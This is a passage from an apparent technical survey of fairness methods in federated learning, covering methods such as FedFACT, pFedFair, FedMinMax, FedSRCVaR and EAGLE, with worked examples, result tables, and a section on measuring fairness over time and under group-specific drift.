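| Insurance, equal opportunity, race | None | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| | Local | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| | Global | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| | Both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
| Skin images, equalized odds, sex | None | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
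| | Local | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| | Global | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| | Both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

Fairness at both levels lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for income, 1.4 for insurance and 6.0 for skin images. That is a loss of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.19 points of accuracy, respectively, for each point taken off the local gap, and 0.16, 0.23 and 0.42 for each point taken off the global gap.

Adding the second limit barely reduced performance for income and insurance. For skin images, the local limits caused nearly all of the performance loss. The insurance results show why a federation can't rely on a global limit alone, since that limit nearly eliminated the global gap but raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163.

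On the test data, the local gaps remained well above the limit of 0.01. The linear program enforces its limits on the data used to set the rule, which for skin images was about 400 per client. Some groups must have been very small once those images were divided by sex and diagnosis.

In another experiment with the skin images, Duan and colleagues varied the share of women at each client. Tightening both the local and global limits from 0.3 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when every client had 40% women, and by 8.1% when the share ranged from 10% to 90%. With the local limits held at 0.05, tightening the global limit did not reduce accuracy in the first case and reduced it by 2.5% in the second. When groups are spread evenly, small local gaps already come close to guaranteeing a small global gap, so the global limit adds little further constraint.

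### Putting a price on each limit

*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) solves the same problem by giving each limit a penalty weight. The server holds the weight for the global limit, and each client holds the weight for its own. If a gap exceeds its limit, the weight rises, and decisions that widen the gap are penalized more heavily. With the weights fixed, each client has an ordinary classification problem in which some errors are penalized more than others.

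One version of FedFACT adjusts the penalties for violating the fairness constraints during training. Each client blends the shared model with a model of its own, and neither model uses a person's group to make a decision. The other version corrects the scores of a model that has already been trained, and it needs to know each person's group. With two outcomes, the correction sets a separate approval threshold for each group at each client.

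In their formula for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the global limit changes the correction for a group in the same way at every client, so only the local limits make thresholds differ between clients. Suppose the global limit lowers group b's threshold from 0.50 to 0.46 at all three banks, and the small bank's own limit lowers it further to 0.42. An applicant from group b with a score of 0.44 can then get a loan only at the small bank.

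Zhang and colleagues used two clients for the court dataset COMPAS and five each for Adult, celebrity photographs and Brazilian exam records. They set all limits on the demographic parity gap to 0.01 and distributed the groups unevenly across clients. The table compares the gaps for the version applied after training with those for federated averaging. "Local" is the largest gap at any client.

| Data | Global gap | Local gap | Accuracy lost, after-training version | Accuracy lost, during-training version | Accuracy lost, linear program |
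|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.277 → 0.014 | 0.359 → 0.064 | 2.4 points | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Adult | 0.177 → 0.013 | 0.231 → 0.027 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Photographs | 0.144 → 0.009 | 0.131 → 0.017 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Exam records | 0.216 → 0.006 | 0.219 → 0.020 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

(They define a gap as the difference between a group and the whole population, so these gaps aren't directly comparable with those of Duan and colleagues.)

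The after-training version lost less accuracy than the linear program on all four datasets and left smaller gaps. This is probably because moving a threshold changes decisions about borderline people, while the linear program's lottery also overrides the model for people with clear scores. When the link between group and outcome also varied across clients, the after-training version lost more accuracy: 4.7 points on COMPAS, 4.0 on Adult, 2.1 on the photographs and 1.5 on the exam records.

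In one of these tests, on COMPAS, the during-training version reached 60.3% accuracy with the global limit, 60.2% with local limits and 61.4% with both. Adding a limit cannot make an exact solution more accurate, so differences of about one percentage point probably come from training and sampling.

Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off as controllable, but their results support this better for global gaps than for local ones. On COMPAS, with the global limit at 0.04, loosening the local limits from 0 to 0.04 reduced the largest local gap from 0.069 to 0.060, even though looser limits should allow larger gaps.

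The during-training version provably approaches the best trade-off if the training losses are convex, which they generally aren't for neural networks, and if each client's model is nearly optimal for the current penalty weights. Another theorem bounds how far fairness gaps on new data from the same distributions can exceed the limits. The bound tightens as clients gain records, but it is too loose to certify a model in practice. For a local demographic parity gap, it exceeds 50 percentage points with a linear rule on nine features, two equally large groups and 10,000 records per client.

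### Personalising only the fairness correction

If only the gaps between groups within each client matter, each client can adapt the shared model to its own population. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong et al., 2025) proved that the best rule under local demographic parity can differ between clients even if the outcome depends on features and group in the same way everywhere. This happens because the correction that loses the least accuracy usually changes decisions about whichever group is smaller at that client.

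Suppose 80% of group a and 50% of group b would repay at each of two equally large banks, and a model predicts repayment perfectly. At the first bank, 90% of applicants are from group a, so approving 80% of both groups misclassifies 3% of applicants. At the second bank, 90% are from group b, so approving 50% of both groups also misclassifies 3%. A single rule that approves equal shares of both groups would have to approve the same share at both banks, and its average error rate would be 15%.

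However, the separate rules leave a global gap of 24 points, because most of group a is at the bank that approves 80% and most of group b is at the bank that approves 50%. Closing that gap while keeping local parity would require equal approval rates at the two banks, which would bring the error rate back to 15%. Client-specific rules achieve local parity with much less error here, but they don't reduce the error required for parity at both levels.

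pFedFair trains a shared model f for accuracy alone and a personal model fₖ at each of m clients. It minimises

(1/m) Σₖ [ Lₖ(f) + λ·( Lₖ(fₖ) + η·ρₖ(fₖ) + (γ/2)·‖fₖ − f‖² ) ],

where Lₖ is the prediction loss at client k and ρₖ measures how strongly the predictions depend on group. The last term keeps each personal model close to the shared one, so a client with few records still benefits from the others' data. The constants λ, η and γ set the strength of each part.

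Lei and colleagues divided Adult and COMPAS among five clients each, one of which had a different majority group from the federation as a whole. The results for that client were:

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: disparity | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no fairness penalty | 85.1% | 0.188 | 65.8% | 0.291 |
| Shared model with penalty | 81.9% | 0.104 | 63.8% | 0.155 |
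| Client trains alone with penalty | 81.9% | 0.037 | 63.0% | 0.045 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 0.031 | 65.4% | 0.051 |

The disparity measure adds the differences in approvals and refusals, so it is twice the demographic parity gap. With the shared model and a penalty, this client lost about as much accuracy as it did training alone and kept a much larger disparity. With a personal model, it lost only 0.4 points of accuracy compared with ordinary federated averaging. The method sets no limit on the global gap, so these results don't show whether the federation as a whole became fairer.

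### Choosing a trade-off after training

The methods described so far require setting a limit or penalty strength before training. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) introduces HetPFL, which lets each client choose its trade-off between accuracy and fairness after training. HetPFL trains a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another model. Its input is a pair of weights, one for accuracy and one for fairness. A bank can enter several pairs, compare the resulting models and pick one without retraining.

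The best trade-offs available to a client form a curve whose position varies between clients, so HetPFL learns which pairs of weights to train on at each client. After the last round, the server learns how to combine the clients' hypernetworks into a global one, giving more influence to the clients that perform best at the chosen trade-off. For this step, clients send the server a transformed version of every record, which is more than federated averaging requires.

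Ye and Tang score a curve by its hypervolume. On a plot of error against the demographic parity gap, this is the area containing outcomes worse than those on the curve. A single model with 20% error and a gap of 0.05 covers 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. With two clients on the Adult dataset, HetPFL scored 0.783 on local data and 0.846 on global data. PraFFL, an earlier method that also learns a curve, scored 0.766 and 0.750. On bank marketing data, HetPFL improved on PraFFL by only 0.003 both locally and globally. With 300 clients on synthetic data, HetPFL scored 0.848 locally and 0.813 globally, compared with 0.789 and 0.621 for PraFFL.

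Good scores at both levels don't mean that one model is fair at both, because the local curve comes from each client's own hypernetwork and the global curve from the combined one. The training objective for the global curve averages a fairness loss computed separately at each client. In the college example, that loss would be zero for the perfect model despite the 48-point gap across the college.

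### Should the same record get the same decision everywhere?

One objection to client-specific rules is that two people who are alike in every recorded respect, including their group, may get different decisions because they applied to different clients. When both college departments admit half of their applicants, a qualified woman is certain of a place in A but has only a 62.5% chance in B. Because of the lottery, two identical applicants to B may also get different decisions.

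One reply is that identical records can describe people in different situations. An income that supports a loan in a town with low rents may not support the same loan in an expensive city. If the records don't include rent, knowing the client helps predict whether the applicant will repay. Duan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both allow the probability of an outcome to differ between clients for people with the same features and group.

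This reply justifies different scores for the same record, but not different thresholds for the same score. Lei and colleagues' result applies to that harder case, because it holds even when features and group predict the outcome in the same way everywhere. In the example with two banks, requiring a single rule with local parity raises the error rate from 3% to 15%. Those errors also harm people, because the banks refuse some who would repay and lend to others who will default.

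The lower error rate is a good reason for the federation to prefer separate rules, but it does little to justify them to an applicant who loses out. The second bank refuses three of every eight creditworthy applicants from group a, all of whom the first bank would have approved. The banks' decisions differ because most of the second bank's other applicants belong to group b, not because the refused applicants are less able to repay.

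How serious this objection is depends on the clients. Competing banks already set their own thresholds, and a refused applicant can try another bank. The objection is stronger for branches of one bank or hospitals in one public system, where people expect a common standard and may be unable to go elsewhere.

A federation can also reduce the need for client-specific thresholds by setting only a global fairness limit. The thresholds can then be the same at every client, although they may still differ between groups. If clients differ only by label shift, a single rule has the same equalized odds gap at every client and overall. Client-specific thresholds are hardest to avoid, and hardest to justify to individuals, when a federation requires local demographic parity from clients with very different populations.

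### What the guarantees cover

None of the four methods guarantees fairness on data that change after training.

| Method | Fairness measures | Level | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Both at once | Limits hold for the distribution used to set the rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same three | Both at once | Convergence, and a loose bound on gaps in new data from the same distributions |
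| Lei and colleagues | Demographic parity | Local | The best locally fair rule can differ by client; no limit on the trained model's gap |
| Ye and Tang | Demographic parity | Local and global, with separate models | Convergence to near the best hypernetwork, under assumptions that neural networks rarely meet |

Client-specific rules can even remove some protection against change. Suppose one bank approves 90% of repayers in both groups and another approves 70% in both. If each group's repayers are split evenly between the banks, the overall true positive rate is 80% for both groups. Now suppose group b's base rates change so that 80% of its repayers are at the second bank. Its overall rate falls to 74%, creating a six-point global gap, although neither bank has changed its rule or developed a local gap. If both banks had approved the same share of repayers, the change in base rates would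 not have created a global gap.

The federation could correct this gap by solving the linear program again with new counts, without retraining the model. But it would need to know which recent applicants will repay, and for new loans that information may take years to arrive.

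## Does equal performance across clients protect demographic groups?

Equal performance across clients protects demographic groups only in special cases, which depend on how the groups are distributed across clients. Many federated learning papers nevertheless use "fairness" to mean equal performance across clients and measure no other kind. Performance across clients does matter, because a hospital or bank gains little from a federation whose model works badly for its own patients or borrowers.

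Researchers measure client parity in two main ways. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning*, use the standard deviation of accuracy across clients,

√( (1/K) Σₖ (Aₖ − Ā)² ),

where Aₖ is the accuracy at client k and Ā is the mean over all K clients. The other common measure is the loss of the worst client. Methods based on it look for the model h that solves

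minimise over h: max over k of Fₖ(h),

where Fₖ is the average loss at client k. This is minimax fairness with clients in place of demographic groups. The two measures can disagree, because a model that is equally bad everywhere has a standard deviation of zero.

Neither formula uses anyone's group. Suppose a shared model has the following accuracy at the three banks:

| | Share of group b | Accuracy, group a | Accuracy, group b | Accuracy, everyone |
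|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 10% | 92% | 72% | 90% |
| Middle bank | 20% | 94% | 74% | 90% |
| Small bank | 40% | 98% | 78% | 90% |

Client parity is perfect, yet at every bank the model is 20 points less accurate for group b than for group a. Over all 100,000 loans, its accuracy is 92.2% for group a and 72.7% for group b. Any bank would notice the gap if it compared its own groups, but not if it only compared itself with the other banks.

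Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference on the census dataset Adult. They gave every client a similar mix of people and formed four groups by gender and income. With federated averaging, accuracy was 82% at the worst client and 20% in the worst group. A method that minimises the worst client's loss gave the same two accuracies. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 percentage points across clients and 32 percentage points across groups.

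The groups are defined partly by income, which is also what the model predicts, so accuracy among high-earning women is the true positive rate for women, and accuracy among low-earning women is one minus the false positive rate for women. The same holds for men, so equal accuracy in all four groups would satisfy equalized odds.

### Minimax fairness for groups instead of clients

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, apply minimax group fairness to federations. They minimise the worst group's loss, where each group's loss L(h, g) is its average over all clients. Their algorithm, FedMinMax, is a federated relative of the centralised method of Diana and colleagues. The server keeps a weight μ_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. They start at the groups' shares of the data. Each round has five steps:

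1. The server divides each group's weight by the group's share of the data and sends the results to the clients with the current model.
2. Each client multiplies every record's loss by the figure for that person's group and takes one training step on all its data.
3. Each client returns its model and its average loss for each group it has.
4. The server averages the models by client size, as in federated averaging.
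5. It calculates each group's loss over all clients, adds a fixed multiple of that loss to the group's weight, and adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose groups a and b make up 90% and 10% of the data and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The server adds 0.1 times each group's loss to its weight, which raises the weights from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.92 and 0.16. It then subtracts 0.04 from each so that they sum to 1, which leaves 0.88 and 0.12. In the next round, a record from group b counts 1.2 times as much as before, and a record from group a 0.98 times as much. Group b's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is larger.

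Papadaki and colleagues proved that FedMinMax produces the same model as the corresponding algorithm on pooled data, given the same starting point and step sizes. As with federated averaging, this holds only if every client takes part in every round and takes one step before averaging.

### When the worst client and the worst group lead to the same model

Training for the worst client amounts to giving each client k a weight λₖ. These weights determine how much each group counts:

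μ_g = Σₖ λₖ · P(G=g ∣ K=k).

If group b makes up 10%, 20% and 40% of applicants at the three banks, client weights can only give it between 10% and 40% of the total weight. Reweighting clients therefore cannot produce a minimax solution for groups that needs a weight of 70% on group b. If all clients have the same mix of groups, client weights cannot change the groups' weights.

The two objectives have the same solution if, for each group, some client has only members of that group, because client weights can then produce any combination of group weights. Even without such clients, the solutions coincide if the clients' mixes allow the group weights that the minimax solution needs. The proof assumes that each group has the same distribution of features and outcomes at every client, so clients may differ only in their group proportions.

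Papadaki and colleagues tested this with 40 clients in three arrangements. For the Adult dataset, they used the same four gender and income groups as Zhang and colleagues. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) is a standard method for minimising the worst client's loss. The table gives each group's loss. A model that always gave both outcomes a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

| Clients | Method | Low-earning men | High-earning men | Low-earning women | High-earning women |
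|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix everywhere | Federated averaging | 0.255 | 0.697 | 0.081 | 1.121 |
| | AFL | 0.263 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 1.096 |
| | FedMinMax | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.347 |
| Only men or only women | Federated averaging | 0.263 | 0.700 | 0.069 | 1.226 |
| | AFL | 0.274 | 0.757 | 0.094 | 1.285 |
| | FedMinMax | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.417 | 0.346 |
| One group each | AFL | 0.418 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.349 |
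| | FedMinMax | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.414 | 0.348 |

AFL matched FedMinMax when each client had data from only one group, as the theorem predicts. When every client had the same mix of groups, AFL did little better than federated averaging.

When each client had only men or only women, protecting the worst-off client slightly hurt the worst-off group. High-earning women had the highest loss, but they were a small minority at their clients. Most of the others there were low-earning women, who were easy to predict, so the average loss was about half that at the men's clients. AFL therefore shifted weight towards men, who ended with 73% of the total weight, compared with 69% when every client had the same mix.

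FedMinMax lowered the highest group loss from about 1.1 to 0.45, but the loss for low-earning women rose almost fivefold. The average loss, weighted by group size, rose from about 0.33 to 0.42. Minimax fairness permits any harm to well-served groups if it helps the worst-served group.

Much of the improvement probably comes from using income to define the groups. High earners are rare in these data, especially among women, and any method that gives a rare outcome more weight will predict it more often. In a test on census employment data with nine groups defined by race alone, FedMinMax reduced the highest group loss only from 0.555 under client parity to 0.545. That test used a simpler model, which may have had less room to improve, but its groups are closer to what people usually mean by demographic groups.

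### Changes in group proportions and changes within a group

Each group's loss keeps its value when only group proportions change, so retraining with the new proportions would aim at the same minimax solution. The worst group's loss also limits the average loss for any future mix of these groups:

Σ_g P(G=g) · L(h, g) ≤ max over g of L(h, g).

In the Adult results where every client had the same mix of groups, changing the groups' proportions could never raise the FedMinMax model's average loss above 0.453. The AFL model's average loss could approach 1.096 if high-earning women became the majority.

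Changes within a group have no such limit. Suppose 90% of group b are employees with a loss of 0.3 and 10% are self-employed with a loss of 1.2. The group's average loss is 0.39, slightly below group a's 0.40, so the server treats group a as the worst group. If the self-employed grow to 40% of group b, its average loss under the same model rises to 0.66. Training gave more weight to group a, but group b now has the higher loss. The same failure can occur between clients if group b is mostly employees at one bank and mostly self-employed people at another.

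### Clients that join later

One response, from Zhang and colleagues, is to treat each combination of client and demographic group as a separate subgroup and minimise the largest subgroup loss. With three banks and two demographic groups, there are six subgroups. A bank's loss is an average over its own subgroups, and a demographic group's loss is an average over its subgroups at all the banks. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a limit on the largest subgroup loss also limits the loss of every bank and every demographic group. Zhang and colleagues call their aim "unified group fairness", but the theorem limits only how large the losses can be, and two losses below the same limit can still differ widely.

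The same argument covers some clients that were absent from training. The limit holds for a fourth bank if its applicants are a new mixture of the existing subgroups, such as group a applicants like the large bank's and group b applicants like the small bank's. If the fourth bank serves seasonal workers unlike anyone at the other three, the limit does not cover its loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a guarantee for arbitrary new clients, and they offer tests instead. They trained with the data divided among clients in one way and tested with it divided in other ways, and their method did better than the alternatives in most cases. Those tests mainly rearranged familiar kinds of records, so they are less demanding than testing on a new client with an unfamiliar population.

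On the Adult dataset with similar clients, the method raised accuracy in the worst group from 20% to 70%. Accuracy at the worst client fell from 82% to 75%. Since the clients were nearly identical, overall accuracy must also have fallen by about seven points.

Finer division also leaves fewer records in each subgroup, and a group's loss at one small client is a noisy measure of how well the model performs for that group. Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with a version that, like Zhang and colleagues' method, has a separate weight for each group at each client. They used photographs of ten kinds of object, treating each kind as a group. With ten clients that all had the same mix, the worst group's loss was about the same for both versions (0.352 and 0.358). With 40 clients, it was 0.351 with shared weights and 0.381 with separate ones.

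### Groups that nobody has named

FedMinMax needs a list of groups and a group label for every record. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, dispense with both. Their method, FedSRCVaR, requires only a minimum group size ρ, as a share of the population, and minimises

(1 − ε) · (average loss of the worst-served share ρ) + ε · (average loss of everyone).

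With ε = 1, this is ordinary training. With ε close to zero, training focuses almost entirely on the people with the highest losses, whoever they are.

By definition, no group that makes up at least a share ρ of the population can have a higher average loss than the ρ worst-served people. With ρ = 0.1, this guarantee covers group b, which has 11,400 of the three banks' 100,000 borrowers. It also covers any other group of at least 10,000 borrowers, even one first defined after training. A group of 5,000 can still have a higher average loss than the 10,000 worst-served borrowers.

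The clients can calculate the first term without pooling their records because it equals

min over c of: c + (1/ρ) · E[max(L − c, 0)],

where L is the loss on a record. The best c is the loss that separates the worst-served share from everyone else. The server sends out the model and the current c, each client improves both on its own data, and the server averages the results. Since all clients share one threshold, a client where many people are badly served contributes more to the worst-served share than a client where few are.

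Such broad protection has a drawback, because the worst-served people may have nothing in common except bad luck. Suppose every applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and nothing in the records distinguishes one from another. The correct score is 0.8 for everyone, which gives a loss of 0.22 for those who repay, 1.61 for those who default and 0.50 on average. For ρ = 0.2, the worst-served share is exactly the people who default. Lowering everyone's score to 0.5 reduces their loss from 1.61 to 0.69, but everyone else's loss also becomes 0.69, so the average is worse. The scores are also no longer calibrated, and the bank no longer learns anything from them. In this example, the same happens for every ρ up to 0.4.

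Papadaki and colleagues report the same effect more generally. For small enough ρ and ε, the best solution is a model that gives all outcomes the same probability. The method therefore works best when ρ is large, which leaves small groups unprotected. A federation that can name the groups it is worried about should usually do so, because it can then use FedMinMax, which protects those groups without also having to protect every subset that happens to get poor results.

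The experiments with FedSRCVaR used intensive-care records from 11 hospitals, employment data from 51 census regions and two image datasets. With ε near zero, FedSRCVaR did about as well on the worst-served records as centralised methods with the same aim. Federated averaging and AFL did worse on those records but often had a lower average loss when ρ was small. Taking several local steps per round worsened worst-case performance when ρ was small. The "worst group" in these results is the set of test records with the highest losses, so the results don't show how much any racial, sex or age group gained.

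### Comparing each client with what it could have achieved

Two proposals from 2026 revise client parity. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) argue in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that equal losses are unreasonable when some clients have harder data. If the lowest possible losses at three banks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, equal losses require a loss of at least 0.5 at every bank. The first two banks would have to accept a worse model without any benefit to the third.

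Their alternative starts from each client's loss gap,

rₖ(h) = Fₖ(h) − Fₖ*,

where Fₖ* is the lowest loss that client k could reach with a model fitted to its own data alone. Loss gap parity asks for a small variance of rₖ across clients. Losses of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55 would satisfy it exactly at the three banks. A negative gap means that the shared model is better for the client than training alone.

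Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty of strength λ for differences between the gaps. In each round, client k's training step gets the weight

1 + (4λ/(K−1)) · Σⱼ (rₖ − rⱼ).

Suppose three clients have gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the weights are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. With λ = 3, they are 3.4, −0.2 and −0.2. The negative weights make training increase the loss at the two clients with smaller gaps.

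One experiment divided images of handwritten digits among five clients, whose share of ambiguous images ranged from none to all.

| Method | Largest loss gap | Smallest loss gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

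Federated averaging already made every client better off than training alone. At λ = 3, the gaps were nearly equal, but every client would have done better training alone. The most useful setting was λ = 0.3, which slightly improved the worst client's position and accuracy without making the gaps more equal. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, with ten very different clients, EAGLE reduced the largest gap from 0.106 to 0.073. Their standard deviations were 0.170 and 0.123, so the improvement could be due to chance.

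Erraji and colleagues point out that EAGLE needs reliable estimates of Fₖ* and clients that are always available. Small clients have the most trouble estimating Fₖ*. A bank with 2,000 loans may fit a poor local model and so overestimate Fₖ*. Its loss gap then looks smaller than it is, and EAGLE gives the bank too little weight.

Their main experiments have no demographic groups, and loss gap parity can hide a disparity between groups as easily as ordinary client parity can. If a bank's own best model is 95% accurate for group a and 70% for group b, a shared model with the same losses has a loss gap of zero for that bank. One could instead compare each group's loss, rather than each client's, with the best achievable for that group. That would prevent a hard-to-predict group from worsening performance for the others, but it would also allow a high loss for group b caused by poor records about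 its members.

### Clients that are often offline

Unlike banks, phones cannot take part in every round. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, use a record of 1,000 phones and count a phone as available when it is charging and on Wi-Fi. Of these phones, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half the time. A measure taken over the participants in a single round misses the phones that are rarely available.

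Their measure adds up what each client gains over the whole of training and divides by its availability:

ũₖ = (1/πₖ) · Σₜ Δₖ(t).

Here Δₖ(t) is the fall in client k's loss in round t if it takes part, and zero otherwise, and πₖ is the share of rounds in which it is available. Cumulative utility parity means that ũₖ is similar at all clients. A phone that is available 80% of the time and gains 8 units has the same ũₖ as one that is available 20% of the time and gains 2. The second phone gets a quarter of the benefit, but parity still holds because it was available a quarter as often.

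The proposed remedy doesn't fit this definition well. The server selects available clients in proportion to 1/πₖ, which is meant to select every client equally often in the long run. If it selects both phones 100 times and each gains one unit per selection, their values are 100/0.8 = 125 and 100/0.2 = 500, which is far from parity. A formula in an appendix by Behfar and Mortier implies the same result. Their theorem that the remedy reduces inequality assumes a different rule, under which every available client has the same chance of selection, and choosing at random among the available phones already comes close to that.

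In Behfar and Mortier's experiment, each of 100 clients had photographs of two out of ten kinds of object, and training lasted 50 rounds. The new method reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% and 67.7% for two earlier methods. The coefficient of variation of ũₖ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 0.28, compared with 0.64 and 0.42. Crediting absent clients with an estimated gain, based on their last saved model, reduced it to 0.19. Accuracy and the selection of clients did not change, because these estimates affect the fairness score but not the model. Behfar and Mortier leave open what happens when clients drop out in long bursts, as phones might during a holiday or a power cut.

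They did not measure demographic groups either, but client selection can affect groups whose phones are available at different rates. Suppose group b owns 20% of the phones, and its phones are available 20% of the time, compared with 60% for group a. Random selection among available phones then draws only 7.7% of participants from group b. Selecting every phone equally often would raise that share to 20% and correct the group's underrepresentation in training. But group b would still be a minority in an average that counts every record equally, and its loss could remain the highest.

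## What does group fairness mean when data arrive over time?

When loan applications arrive month after month, a fairness definition must specify the period it covers. "Both groups get loans at the same rate" could refer to this quarter's applicants, the past year's, or everyone since the bank introduced the model. A model can meet this definition over one of these periods but not the others.

Let nᵢ(g) be the number of applicants from group g in period i, and Aᵢ(g) the number the model approves. The demographic parity gap over the last w periods is

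D(t, w) = Σ Aᵢ(a) / Σ nᵢ(a) − Σ Aᵢ(b) / Σ nᵢ(b),

where each sum runs from i = t − w + 1 to the current period t. With w = 1, this is the per-period disparity. A fixed w above 1 gives the sliding-window disparity, which drops the oldest period whenever a new one arrives. With w = t, the sums go back to the start, which gives the cumulative disparity. For equal opportunity, n and A count only people who repay.

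Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group in each of two periods.

| | Group a approved | Group b approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | +20 points |
| Period 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −20 points |
| Cumulative | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |

The cumulative gap is zero, although neither period was fair. Opposite gaps at two banks cancel out in the same way. If the pattern kept alternating, the gap over a sliding window of two periods would always be zero, while the average absolute gap per period would be 20 points.

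Decisions can also show no gap in any single period but a large gap cumulatively. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, shown here with periods of 100 decisions. In the first period, one applicant is from group a and 99 are from group b, and the model refuses them all. In the second, 99 are from group a and one is from group b, and the model approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period but 98 points over the two combined. This is the college example with periods in place of departments.

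Cano and colleagues prove that if both groups have the same number of applicants in every period, the cumulative gap cannot exceed the largest per-period gap. As with clients, the group sizes can differ as long as both groups' applicants are spread over the periods in the same proportions. If both groups' approval rates stay between 50% and 55% in every period, the cumulative gap cannot exceed 5 percentage points, however many applicants each group has.

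Their simulations of ten periods of 50 decisions kept the demographic parity gap within a limit in each period separately. The cumulative gap also stayed within the limit in 96% of runs, although no run had groups of equal size throughout. But the simulations drew every period's applicants from the same distribution, so they don't show what happens when the mix of applicants changes.

### How quickly each measure reacts

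Suppose a bank has the same number of applicants from each group every quarter and no gap between the groups for four years. A gap of 20 points then appears, lasts four quarters and disappears.

| End of quarter | This quarter | Last four quarters | Since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (before the gap) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 (first quarter with the gap) | 20 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 (last quarter with the gap) | 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
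| 21 (gap gone) | 0 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

The cumulative gap barely changes when the problem starts and is still there a year after the problem ends. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) give a general reason in *Algorithmic Fairness*: after t decisions, one more decision can change an average by at most 1/t. Once a bank has decided on 10,000 applicants from group b, the next decision can change that group's cumulative approval rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

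Measuring the gap over shorter periods shows changes sooner, but the result varies more by chance. If a model approves half of each group in the long run, and 50 people from each group apply in a period, the gap between the groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Even within a sliding window, gaps that favor one group at one time can cancel gaps that favor another group later. *Continuous Fairness On Data Streams* addresses this by dividing each window into smaller blocks and requiring fairness in every block. Ghosh, Du and colleagues built a system on this idea, CoBLOC, which reorders the items in a window when a block fails the test. Reordering could help when people view items in sequence, but it would not change a bank's past refusals.

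### Which period suits which decision

The right period for measuring fairness depends on whether a later benefit can make up for an earlier loss. Cano and colleagues describe a company that hires a customer service team in a country with two official languages. The company wants the numbers of speakers of the two languages to differ by no more than 10% of the team. Customers deal with the finished team, so the cumulative count is what matters. By contrast, if a bank refuses an applicant in March, that applicant gains nothing when the bank approves someone else from the same group in June.

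Timing can affect fairness even when each group receives the same total. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In the first plan, one country receives 20,000 in each of the first two months, and the other receives 20,000 in each of the last two. In the second plan, both countries receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, one country has no vaccines for the first two months.

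*Remembering to Be Fair* and *Fairness Shields* use "long-term fairness" for a test at the end and "periodic fairness" for a test at regular dates. In both papers, the periodic test is cumulative, so it covers everything since the start rather than only the latest period. In the two-period example, it would give a gap of 20 points after the first period and zero after the second.

*Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019) measures demographic parity separately in each chunk of incoming data. Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi object in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) that gaps too small to matter in one period can add up. They cite evidence that the pay gap between Black and white college graduates was small at hiring but grew over time. In their experiments, methods that corrected only recent outcomes could leave a substantially larger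 cumulative gap.

Their argument is strongest when the same people return, as employees and repeat borrowers do. If the applicants are new each time, a steady gap of 5 percentage points between the groups stays at 5 points in the cumulative measure. Because the measure is a difference in rates, it does not show that the number of people harmed is growing. A bank that aims for a cumulative gap of zero could also offset past favouritism towards group a by favouring group b now, as in the two-period example.

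Iosifidis and colleagues also assume that each person's true outcome is known before the next person arrives. A loan's outcome is not known that soon, so a bank cannot measure the equal opportunity gap for this quarter's applicants until long after the quarter ends.

### Drift that affects one group

Salazar and colleagues define group-specific drift as a change in the relation between features and outcome in one group only. If the affected group is b, then

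P_t(Y ∣ X, G=b) ≠ P_{t−1}(Y ∣ X, G=b), while P_t(Y ∣ X, G=a) = P_{t−1}(Y ∣ X, G=a).

In the distributed form, each client k has its own relation P_{k,t}(Y ∣ X, G), and the change can reach clients at different times or never reach some of them. For example, hospitals might introduce a new drug in different years, and the drug might cause side effects mainly in older patients. After a hospital adopts the drug in 2026, its data may resemble data from a hospital that adopted it in 2024 more than its own earlier data.

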